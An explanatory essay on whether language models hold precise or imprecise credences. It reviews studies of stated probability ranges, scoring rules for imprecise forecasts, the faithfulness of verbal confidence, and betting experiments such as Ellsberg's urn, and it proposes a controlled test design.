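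An incomplete list causes a more serious problem. A precise believer might give two listed answers 0.7 and 0.1, and leave 0.2 for answers that aren't on the list. Her score would be 0.2, even though her credences are precise.

The prompt also largely determines whether a model's credence seems precise or imprecise. An agent with an imprecise credence can't truthfully offer prices that sum to $1, because its buying prices are its lower probabilities, which sum to less than 1. Yet the same models gave prices in response to one prompt and ranges in response to another. The program also rejects prices that don't sum to $1, so it discards some answers that might have revealed an imprecise credence.

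### Separating noise from ignorance

Yang and colleagues tested whether the ranges respond correctly to both kinds of uncertainty, using a puzzle in which they could control each. The model sees examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new word. The rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet and moves the last letter to the front, so LAMP becomes CYNZ. Each letter of the result then switches to lower case with probability *p*. Changing *p* changes how random the outcome is, while adding examples reduces the model's ignorance of the rule. The researchers ignored capitalization when marking the answers.

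The researchers put 80 examples in the prompt and raised *p* from 0 to 0.5. The entropy of the prices rose roughly in proportion, and so did the uncertainty the model reported when asked for a single confidence value. The stated ranges and the spread across runs barely changed, while the possibility measure rose somewhat. The researchers then held *p* at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. The ranges narrowed as the model made fewer errors, but the single confidence value still indicated high uncertainty.

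This is good evidence that the range isn't just the single confidence value in another form. But the comparison may be unfair to the single value, because a model that takes "correct" to include capitalization should remain unsure even after learning the rule. When *p* is 0.25, a four-letter result stays entirely in capitals only 32% of the time. The experiment tested only one model, GPT-5 mini, on one kind of puzzle. A precise Bayesian's stated ranges could also follow the same pattern.

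### Results on ordinary questions

The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, on 200-question samples from three question sets. On the two sets that include questions with several right answers, the entropy of the prices identified those questions better than any other measure tested, including semantic entropy and asking the model outright whether the question was ambiguous.

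The table gives each measure's AUROC for detecting wrong answers to questions with one right answer. "Best of four" means the model gave confidence values for its four leading answers and the researchers used the value for the first.

| Model | Questions | Single confidence | Best of four | Stated range | Several runs | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
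| GPT-5 | MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.678 |

Asking GPT-5 for a range was hardly better than asking for one number. For Gemini, asking for a range raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.05. Some of that gain may come from making the model consider alternatives, since listing four answers also helped a little.

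The self-reflection test compared the answer a model chose with the answer its stated probabilities implied. On AmbigQA, the models' choices matched the answer with the highest lower probability more often than the answer with the highest upper probability or the highest single stated probability. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the choices fit a cautious rule for imprecise probabilities.

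This conclusion needs a stricter test, because the rules give the same answer to most easy questions. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability range of 0.35 to 0.45, B a range of 0.30 to 0.60, and C a range of 0 to 0.30. An agent following the cautious rule would pick A, while one with precise credences at or near the midpoints would pick B. Questions like this could distinguish the two kinds of agent, but the published match rates pool all the questions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the stated uncertainty is approximately rational, and that nobody can fully verify this.

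### Why a score can't simply reward honest ranges

None of these prompts attaches a consequence to the model's answer. Log loss scores single probabilities against what happens, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no fixed rule can do this well for ranges.

On one definition, a scoring rule is proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability function in the forecaster's credal set. Someone who knows nothing about whether it will rain would honestly report a range of 0 to 1, while someone with a precise credence of 0.6 would report just 0.6.

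1. The first forecaster's set includes the function that gives rain 0.6. Under that function, reporting 0 to 1 must do at least as well as reporting 0.6.
2. The second forecaster has only that function. Under it, reporting 0.6 must do at least as well as reporting 0 to 1.
3. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score when the probability of rain is 0.6.

The same argument works for every other probability, so an honest precise forecaster can never expect to do better than someone who always says "0 to 1". The theorem extends this to all other ranges, so a proper rule must give every forecast the same score for a given outcome. A proper rule could still punish someone who called an outcome impossible and then saw it happen, but this small exception doesn't help with ordinary ranges.

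Singh and colleagues get around the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. If this decision maker announces in advance how he will turn a range into a single probability, the forecaster can work out which report suits her. A fixed method still doesn't make her honest. If he always uses the midpoint, then 0.4 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.7 and exactly 0.5 all lead to the same decision and the same score. The solution is to choose the method at random after the report. For a report from q₁ to q₂, the decision maker draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 and acts on

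a = (1 − λ)q₁ + λq₂

The forecaster knows he will draw λ this way, but not which value he will get. Suppose her credal set for rain runs from 0.4 to 0.6, every value of λ is equally likely, and her penalty is the squared difference between *a* and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). For each λ, she uses the same weight to resolve her own indecision, taking (1 − λ) × 0.4 + λ × 0.6 as her probability of rain.

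| Report | Expected penalty, midpoint always used | Expected penalty, random λ | Actual average with random λ if it rains on half of the days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.273 |

When λ is random, the forecaster expects the lowest penalty if she reports honestly, although the nearest alternatives are only about 1% worse. Singh and colleagues confirm that no other report does as well in a simulation with the same interval.

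The last column shows why this can't easily become a training method. Rain doesn't depend on λ, so over many actual days the average penalty for a range is higher than for its midpoint, by one twelfth of the square of the range's width. Fine-tuning a model on these penalties would teach it to report a single number. The simplest loss for second-order reports, which Bengs and colleagues examined, has the same effect.

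The method could still be used to question a model. The questioner would have to explain the random draw to the model, have grounds for thinking that it was trying to minimize the penalty, and assume that it settles its own indecision with the same λ, as the forecaster in the example does. If an agent were known to reason this way, its report would show whether its credence was precise, but we don't know whether a language model reasons this way.

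### How faithful stated confidence is

Most research on whether models state their confidence honestly covers single numbers or words such as "likely", not ranges. Small models often fail to state even a single informative confidence level. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

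Larger models' statements of confidence carry more information, though it may not be about correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Four models that answered without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, took two multiple-choice tests. Their numerical confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, while their token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80. Their confidence ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26, in all eight combinations of model and test.

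Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. Consistent with this, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's activations encode its accuracy and its stated confidence in nearly perpendicular directions.

Although these results make stated confidence a worse guide to the truth, they strengthen the case for treating it as evidence of belief, because a believer's report should match its later behavior. But the match may reflect a general tendency to stand by an answer, which need not correspond to a probability.

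A common measure of faithfulness compares how decisive a model sounds with how consistent its answers are. The score is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two, as described in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026). If a model sounds 95% sure of a claim that 60% of its samples support, its score for that claim is 0.65. The final score gives equal weight to each level of confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounded certain would score 0.5, but one that always sounded exactly half sure would score about 0.75, so even 0.7 is a poor result.

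Models and readers may also attach different probabilities to the same word. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers. On average, the models ranked the expressions as people do but gave most of them somewhat higher values. "Possible" came out at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. In a second test, each model turned a number into a word and then, in a separate conversation, turned the word back into a number. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25.

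So even the best of these models can't convey a credence in words to within 0.01, the tolerance used earlier for an effectively precise credence.

A model can also define a word sensibly but use it differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a value to each expression based on how often GPT-4o was right when it used that expression on science questions. The value for "almost certain" was 0.68, compared with 0.92 for people, and the value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85. Some of these values probably rest on few answers, since the value for "likely" was exactly 0. In the test by Petridis and colleagues, GPT-4o was only 7 points off after turning numbers into words and back, so it misjudges when to use the words more than what they mean.

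### Imitating human hedging

Models learn to talk about uncertainty from text written by people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, and that they round numbers to multiples of five or ten when they don't know the exact value. A model trained on such text could say "60 to 70%" because a careful person would, even if it has no corresponding range of probabilities.

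Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different social settings, casting the model, for example, as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The models changed how they expressed uncertainty. In the neutral setting, most used either words or numbers, or neither, but when addressing a monarch they often used both. Their calibration also changed sharply. In a separate analysis, the expressions most frequent in several collections of text also tended to be most frequent in the models' answers. The researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those collections, but the result fits the suggestion in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) that stated confidence may partly mimic the language of the training data.

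### Reading a narrow or wide range

A wide range doesn't by itself indicate an imprecise credence. The Bayesian with the Beta(9, 1) prior gives the next trial a probability of exactly 0.90. If someone asks her for the smallest and largest plausible probabilities of success, she can sensibly interpret the question as being about the underlying chance and answer 0.72 and 0.99, the bounds of the middle 90% of her second-order distribution. A model could interpret the question the same way, and a prompt that demands two numbers makes it hard for the model to report a single probability.

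A narrow range is weak evidence of a precise credence. If a model states 0.89 to 0.91 and then 0.70 to 0.75 when someone rephrases the question, its two answers differ by more than the width of either range. It may have no stable belief about the question, or it may have one that it reports badly. Overconfident training data would also produce narrow ranges.

Stability is therefore the first thing to check, and it is easy to test. An experimenter can vary the wording, the order of the answers and the social setting, and can let the model choose between a number and a range. The experimenter can also ask about the opposite event: a model that gives a probability of 0.4 to 0.7 for rain should give 0.3 to 0.6 for no rain. The published tests omit many of these checks. Yang and colleagues report one wording for each kind of request, and Petridis and colleagues say that they didn't test paraphrases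 of their instructions.

Passing these checks would show only that a model states ranges consistently, and someone would still need to connect the ranges to its behavior. Choices between bets would test this most directly, but a version of Kumaran's experiment would be a useful start. Experimenters could ask for both a single probability and a range, then compare questions on which the model gave the same single probability but ranges of different widths. If the rewards and penalties stayed the same, an agent with precise credences would use only the single probability to decide whether to commit to an answer. If models held back more often when the range was wide, the range would help us predict their choices even when we already knew the single probability.

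## Inferring credences from choices between bets

Choosing between bets at least requires a model to give up one option for another, which stating a range of probabilities does not. Philosophers since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have used betting behaviour to define degrees of belief. But a choice depends on what an agent wants and how it decides, as well as on what it believes, so any single choice is consistent with many beliefs. The useful tests look for patterns of choices that some belief states can't produce.

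### Prices and small improvements

If an agent cares only about the average payoff, a gap between its highest buying price and its lowest selling price points to a credal set. For example, an agent whose credal set runs from 0.6 to 0.9 for rain tomorrow would buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for at most 60 cents, and sell it for no less than 90 cents. An agent with no stable belief will give prices that shift with the wording of the question, and may sell the ticket for less than it would pay for it. Yang and colleagues could not have found a gap between buying and selling prices with their betting prompt, because they used it to get only one price per answer.

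Precise agents can show a gap too. Someone who dislikes risk will pay less than 50 cents for a ticket on a fair coin and want more than 50 cents to take the other side. An experimenter should measure the gap on a fair coin first and then check whether the gap on rain is larger.

Language models may also need a correction in the other direction. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models for the most they would pay for items such as a mug, a notebook or a raffle ticket, and the least they would accept to sell them. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it, but every model tested gave a lower average price for selling than for buying. No credal set can explain this, because a lower probability never exceeds an upper one. The words "buy" and "sell" apparently shift a model's numbers for reasons unrelated to belief.

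Adding a small bonus to one option can help test whether an agent is indifferent or undecided, without using prices. The bonus breaks a tie between equally good options but may not settle a choice between options that the agent can't compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point in reply to theorists who argue that choices can't distinguish indifference from indecision, since an agent who has to choose will pick something in either case.

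For example, suppose one ticket pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $10 if some obscure claim is true. If an agent's credal set gives the claim probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7, the coin ticket is worth $5 and the claim ticket is worth between $4 and $7. An agent with a precise credence of 0.5 in the claim would take whichever ticket came with a 50-cent bonus. For the agent with the credal set, neither ticket is better under every probability function in the set until the bonus exceeds $1 on the claim ticket or $2 on the coin ticket. These amounts add up to $3, which is the prize times the width of the credal interval, so a series of bonuses, or sweeteners, can measure the width.

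If a model has to name one ticket, the experimenter can only look for choices that stay erratic across a range of sweeteners. Noise would also make the point at which a precise agent switches less sharp, but it should have about the same effect when both tickets have known odds.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which many people's choices seem to rule out a single probability function. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of four bets offers the same prize.

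| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, which gives them known odds both times. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. An expected-utility maximiser weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Such an agent prefers I to II only if

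r > b

and prefers IV to III only if

b + y > r + y

Subtracting *y* from both sides of the second inequality gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first, so no single probability function can produce both preferences.

An agent with a credal set that judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning will have these preferences, because that chance is 1/3 for I and 0 for II, and 2/3 for IV and 1/3 for III. Under a more permissive rule, the agent may choose any bet that is best under at least one probability function in its set. All four bets are then acceptable, so the absence of Ellsberg's pattern doesn't show that a credence is precise. An agent that chose at random would pick I and IV a quarter of the time, and II and III just as often, so the evidence for aversion to unknown odds is how much more often an agent picks the first pair than the second.

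Ellsberg choices don't show that an agent has a credal set either. An agent with a second-order distribution over the urn's contents could make the same choices if it penalised bets whose chances of winning vary a lot across that distribution, though not if it only averaged those chances.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) show in *Ever since Ellsberg* how to get more information from each person. In the experiment they analysed, 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three securities, whose prices changed from one choice to the next. Each security paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown way.

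This design can reproduce Ellsberg's pattern without his urn. Suppose the security with known odds has the middle price in two rounds, while the other two securities swap the lowest and highest prices. Someone who in both rounds buys more of the known security than of the cheapest one would have to give each of the other two states a probability below 1/3, which is impossible because those probabilities sum to 2/3.

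Dembo and colleagues scored how well each theory fitted a person's choices by the share of the budget the person would have to be wasting if the theory were true, with a score of 0.9 meaning about 10%. Only 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities, compared with 68.2% for a broad class of theories that allow several probability functions. The broad class includes expected utility as a special case, so it could not have fitted worse. In a fairer comparison, a specific model of ambiguity attitudes was the better fit for 42.9% of people, and a model with one probability function was the better fit for 44.8%. Language models may differ as much as people do, so experimenters should test each one separately.

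### Elga's pair of bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational agents always have precise credences. In the encyclopedia's version of his example, an agent learns that she will be offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

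If the agent's probability of heads is *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. She should take A if *p* is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so any precise agent who cares only about average winnings takes at least one. If her credal set runs from 0 to 1, each bet is worth somewhere between −$10 and $15, and refusing either one seems permissible. She may then refuse both and forgo a sure $5. Elga argued that no reasonable rule for imprecise credences forbids this.

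Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hasn't established this. According to the encyclopedia, Chandler, Sahlin and Weirich identified a kind of rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged the point. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think that rule has odd consequences elsewhere. They argue that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets, as long as it doesn't require refusing them. They also note that Elga's argument, if valid, would also show that no two goods are incommensurable, which seems too strong.

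These replies are persuasive, but the dispute is about what a rational agent should do. To diagnose a language model, we only need to know which choices a precise agent would never make. A precise agent may still refuse both bets if she considers them separately and minds losses more than 1.5 times as much as she values gains, since on a fair coin each bet is an even chance of losing $10 or winning $15. Experimenters should therefore also offer the bets on a fair coin to check for this. They should describe both offers in the same conversation, because otherwise the model lacks the information needed to work out that accepting both guarantees a gain.

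### Looking precise and looking imprecise

An agent with a credal set can behave exactly like one with a precise credence. Suppose the probability functions in its set give rain probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9, but it always acts on the one that gives 0.75. It buys and sells each bet at the same price, any sweetener breaks a tie, and it never shows Ellsberg's pattern or refuses both of Elga's bets. Its bets don't reveal the other functions, so under the working definition it would count as effectively sharp over that range of choices.

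Some similar rules do lead to bets that an agent with precise credences would not make. An agent that prices every ticket at the midpoint of Walley's interval looks precise when there are two possible outcomes, but not when there are three. Suppose it has seen eight draws from a bag with three colours of marble. With s = 2, its midpoint for each colour is (count + 1)/10. The counts sum to 8, so the three midpoints sum to 1.1. The agent would therefore pay $1.10 for a set of three tickets, one on each colour, that is certain to return only $1.

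If the experimenter only offers bets on rain, an agent that always acts on its lower probabilities looks like one with a precise but pessimistic credence. Bets on no rain distinguish the two. For example, the first agent might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, but only 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. An agent with a precise credence of 0.6 in rain would pay up to 40 cents for the second ticket.

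It can also be a mistake to infer imprecise credences from Ellsberg choices, because an agent with precise credences can make them. According to the encyclopedia, Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people use habits learned from real life, where someone who offers a bet often has an advantage. For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the person offering a bet has filled the urn to make it lose, and otherwise expects equal numbers of blue and yellow. Bet II then has a chance of 0.8 × 1/3, or 0.27, which is worse than the 0.33 for bet I. Bet III has a chance of 0.33 + 0.27 = 0.60, which is worse than the 0.67 for bet IV. The agent therefore chooses I and IV with precise probabilities. These choices don't contradict each other, because the agent's probability of blue is 0.27 when the bet offered wins on blue and 0.40 when it wins on red or yellow.

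Language models may show similar suspicion, since their training text contains many trick questions. Tak and colleagues published a reasoning trace in which a model choosing between $20 and $30 considered whether the $30 was a trap. They had steered the model toward anger, so the example shows only that such reasoning can occur.

### Betting that varies for no reason

Mahtani looks for imprecision in unstable choices rather than in price gaps. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* starts from de Finetti's test, in which an agent names a betting rate before learning which side of the bet she must take, so a dishonest rate could leave her with a bad deal. For a fair coin, she would name 0.5 every time. For the claim that her neighbour has a tin of sardines, she might refuse to go below 0.1 or above 0.8 but have no reason to say 0.356 rather than 0.357. In almost identical circumstances, with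 the same evidence and no lapse of rationality, she might have named a different number. Mahtani therefore defines the agent's credal state by the choices she would make across all those circumstances.

This test is easier to run on a language model than on a person, who would remember her last answer. An experimenter can start many fresh conversations with the same weights and evidence. If the model always gives 0.5 for the coin but values from 0.1 to 0.8 for the sardines, its behaviour fits Mahtani's account. If its rates for the coin also vary, it may have no stable belief state.

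Random noise around a precise credence could be larger for unfamiliar subjects, which would produce the same contrast. At a temperature of 0, a model will usually repeat the same number, however arbitrary it is, so experimenters should vary irrelevant details of the prompt instead of relying on random sampling alone.

### What language models choose

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues reported a test in which models from the open Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families chose between two urns. Half the balls in one urn were red, and the other urn held an unspecified mix of red and black balls. Drawing a red ball won the same prize from either urn. In one prompt, each urn held 50 balls and the prize was $30. The researchers varied the prize and randomised the order of the options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix almost every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo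 3 7B Instruct seemed to be an exception, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options.

The published prompts pay only on red, so these choices don't rule out a precise credence, even though they look like an extreme aversion to unknown odds. An agent with a precise credence that red was slightly less likely than black in the unknown urn would choose the known urn every time. An agent that gave red exactly 0.5 could do the same if it always broke ties in favor of the known urn. Adding bets on black would test for a low credence in red, and offering a slightly smaller prize on the known urn would test for a tie.

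The models' choices also changed without any change in the evidence about the urn. Tak and colleagues steered two of the models by adding a direction associated with sadness to their internal activations, and both chose the known urn less often. When they put sadness into the prompt instead, one of the two, Qwen3-4B, chose the known urn modestly more often.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (July 2026), Helzner measured how closely the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, follow expected utility. One of the two tasks used 30 gambles on urns, with prizes of up to $3 and three levels of ambiguity. Each model wrote an assessment of every gamble and then chose from menus of two to four gambles, making about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. The analysis assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α ×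 expected utility). When α is 0, every option is equally likely to be chosen, and as α grows, the model becomes more likely to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

For GPT-4o on the urns, the estimate of α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5, with a 0.98 probability that the overall trend was downward. If one gamble's expected utility is 0.02 higher than another's, the odds that the model chooses it are about 9 to 1 when α is 110 and about 3 to 1 when α is 52. Claude's estimates ranged from 53 to 85, with no clear trend.

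A high α is not evidence of a precise credence, because Helzner's method estimates the model's beliefs from the same choices as α and lets those beliefs differ freely from gamble to gamble. If a model avoids ambiguous gambles, the method can fit it as a consistent maximiser with pessimistic beliefs. Any choices that pessimistic beliefs can't explain lower α and look like noise. Helzner points out that the method can't separate an attitude to ambiguity from distorted beliefs or randomness.

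### Letting the model abstain

Most of these tests force the model to choose, which can hide indecision. Models often give an answer even when a question plainly has none. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (August 2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of 50 items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In the hard cases, neither bundle was better item by item, so the ranking didn't settle the question. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, said they couldn't decide in only 0% to 20% of responses, depending on the model and the type of ranking. In at least 80%, they favoured the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20.

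The answers to these questions show that a model can apply a fixed rule when the evidence doesn't settle which option to choose. Two of the models never abstained on a set of 60 such comparisons, at either temperature 0 or 1. A model can therefore choose consistently even when the question is open, which limits what we can conclude when it passes Mahtani's test. The questions were about someone else's preferences, so the answers don't reveal whether the models' own credences are precise.

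Offering a way to abstain helps in some cases and hurts in others. In another task, models received 150 statements of the form "this person prefers X to Y" about 100 items and had to infer whether one item ranked above another. When the statements didn't determine the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never identified this in its free responses, but it always did when given a multiple-choice option for "not enough information". On questions that did have an answer, the same option lowered its accuracy from 100% to 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 100% on the questions without a determinable answer and stayed at 100% on the others.

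With other prompts, models abstain very often. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were one of these two. When the researchers allowed the same answers in concrete dilemmas, some models almost never committed to an action, while Llama models mostly still did.

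The method also affected how well the models' stated values predicted their choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could abstain on the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could abstain in both, the correlation for many fell to around zero or below, partly because the researchers dropped the neutral answers and had few choices left to rank.

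We can therefore learn little about a model's beliefs from its abstention rate alone. "Equal preference" should mean indifference, in which case a small sweetener would break the tie, while "depends" might mean that the model can't compare the options. An experimenter could test this by adding a sweetener after each kind of answer. A model may also abstain for unrelated reasons. In one trace from Tak and colleagues, a model choosing between $20 and $30 considered answering "indifferent" because an AI can't receive money.

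### Labels, prompts and famous puzzles

An option's label can affect a model's choice more than a small difference in value. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between two investments by replying with a single letter. In some trials the investments were identical. On a scale where 1 means treating both labels alike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000, and only two of the 12 models scored above 0.3. Yet all 12 reliably favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk.

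Buchanan and Foster correct for this by presenting each menu twice, with the options swapped the second time. Suppose a model's preference for one investment adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing it, and the label "A" adds 1.2 to the log-odds of answering "A". When the preferred investment is labelled A, the log-odds of answering "A" are 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. When it is labelled B, they are 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The model leans toward "A" both times, but half the difference between the two figures gives the 0.8 that comes from its preference.

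Without this correction, a label effect can be mistaken for a credal set. The model will keep leaning toward "A" until a sweetener on the other option is worth more than 1.2, so small improvements will seem to make no difference. Irrelevant options can also distort the results. When Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two, the odds between those two often changed. An option to abstain might have the same effect.

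The wording of a task can determine how a model responds. When Tak and colleagues primed a model with fear, it refused almost every gamble, whatever the odds. Some of their tests of rationality told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so those results show whether a model can follow that instruction, not how it chooses by default. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 well-known puzzles from psychology. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers somewhat more rational.

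A model may answer a famous puzzle by recalling the usual human answer. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to puzzles about preferences, which they suggest may be partly due to training on human feedback. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of six puzzles, and the older Claude 2 on one. But the puzzles and the usual human answers are widely published, so better recall could produce the same trend. Ellsberg's urn is also well known, so a model's choices there may reflect recall rather than its beliefs.

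### A test with controls

A better test would use containers that don't appear in the literature, with numbers that avoid ties. For example, suppose a sealed crate holds 100 tags. Thirty are squares, and the other 70 are circles or triangles in an unknown proportion. A ticket pays $10 if a tag drawn from the crate has the winning shape. Since the probabilities of circle and triangle sum to 0.70, at least one must be 0.35 or more. A precise agent who cares only about average winnings therefore can't choose the square ticket over both of the others, however it breaks ties.

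To reduce suspicion, the prompt should say that a machine sealed the crate before anyone wrote the bets, and that a coin toss then decided whether the circle or the triangle ticket would be on offer. The model should choose after learning the result of the toss. If it chose before the toss, its chance of winning with the ticket on offer would be half the probability of circle plus half the probability of triangle, which is 0.35 whatever the crate contains, so the ambiguity would disappear.

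The experimenter then adds a fixed payment to one ticket and finds the amount at which the model switches tickets. The table lists payments added to the circle or triangle ticket as positive and payments added to the square ticket as negative. The credal set gives each unknown shape a probability between 0.10 and 0.60.

| Belief state and rule | Switching point, circle | Switching point, triangle | Sum of the implied probabilities |
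|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, 0.35 for each shape | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | 0.70 |
| Credal set, acts on the lowest value | +$2.00 | +$2.00 | 0.20 |
| Credal set, chooses arbitrarily when its members disagree | Anywhere from −$3.00 to +$2.00 | Anywhere from −$3.00 to +$2.00 | Varies between trials |
| Credal set, always acts on the member that gives circle 0.25 | +$0.50 | −$1.50 | 0.70 |
| No stable belief state | Depends on wording and layout | Depends on wording and layout | No consistent value |

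A second crate with 30 squares, 35 circles and 35 triangles provides a baseline. Both precise and imprecise agents should switch at −$0.50 there, so a different switching point, or the lack of a sharp one, reflects noise, risk attitudes or a reaction to the format. Only a difference in switching between the two crates is evidence of a credal set, and an agent that penalises spread in a second-order distribution could also produce that difference.

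Each choice should take place in a fresh conversation. The experimenter should vary the label and the position of each ticket separately, which gives four layouts. The experimenter shouldn't tell the model to maximise anything or play a role. With payments from −$4 to +$3 in steps of 25 cents, there are 29 amounts and 116 choices per ticket. Two tickets and two crates bring the total to 464, and using 20 cover stories brings it to 9,280. Half of the stories could include an option to express no preference, to show how much that option changes the other choices.

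The experimenter can use the same crates to measure price gaps by offering to buy or sell a circle ticket at a stated price, rather than asking for a number, and repeating the offer at many prices in random order. An agent with a precise credence of 0.35 would buy below $3.50 and sell above it. A cautious agent with the credal set would buy only below $1 and sell only above $6. If the model's choices between tickets imply a credal set but the gap between its buying and selling prices is no larger than the baseline, the credal reading has failed to predict new behaviour.

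Even this test can't detect an imprecise agent that always acts on one probability function from its set. Its implied probabilities in the table, 0.25 and 0.45, sum to 0.70, just as a precise agent's would. Swapping the names of the shapes would show whether the model merely favours the word "triangle", but not whether it also holds probability functions that never affect its choices.
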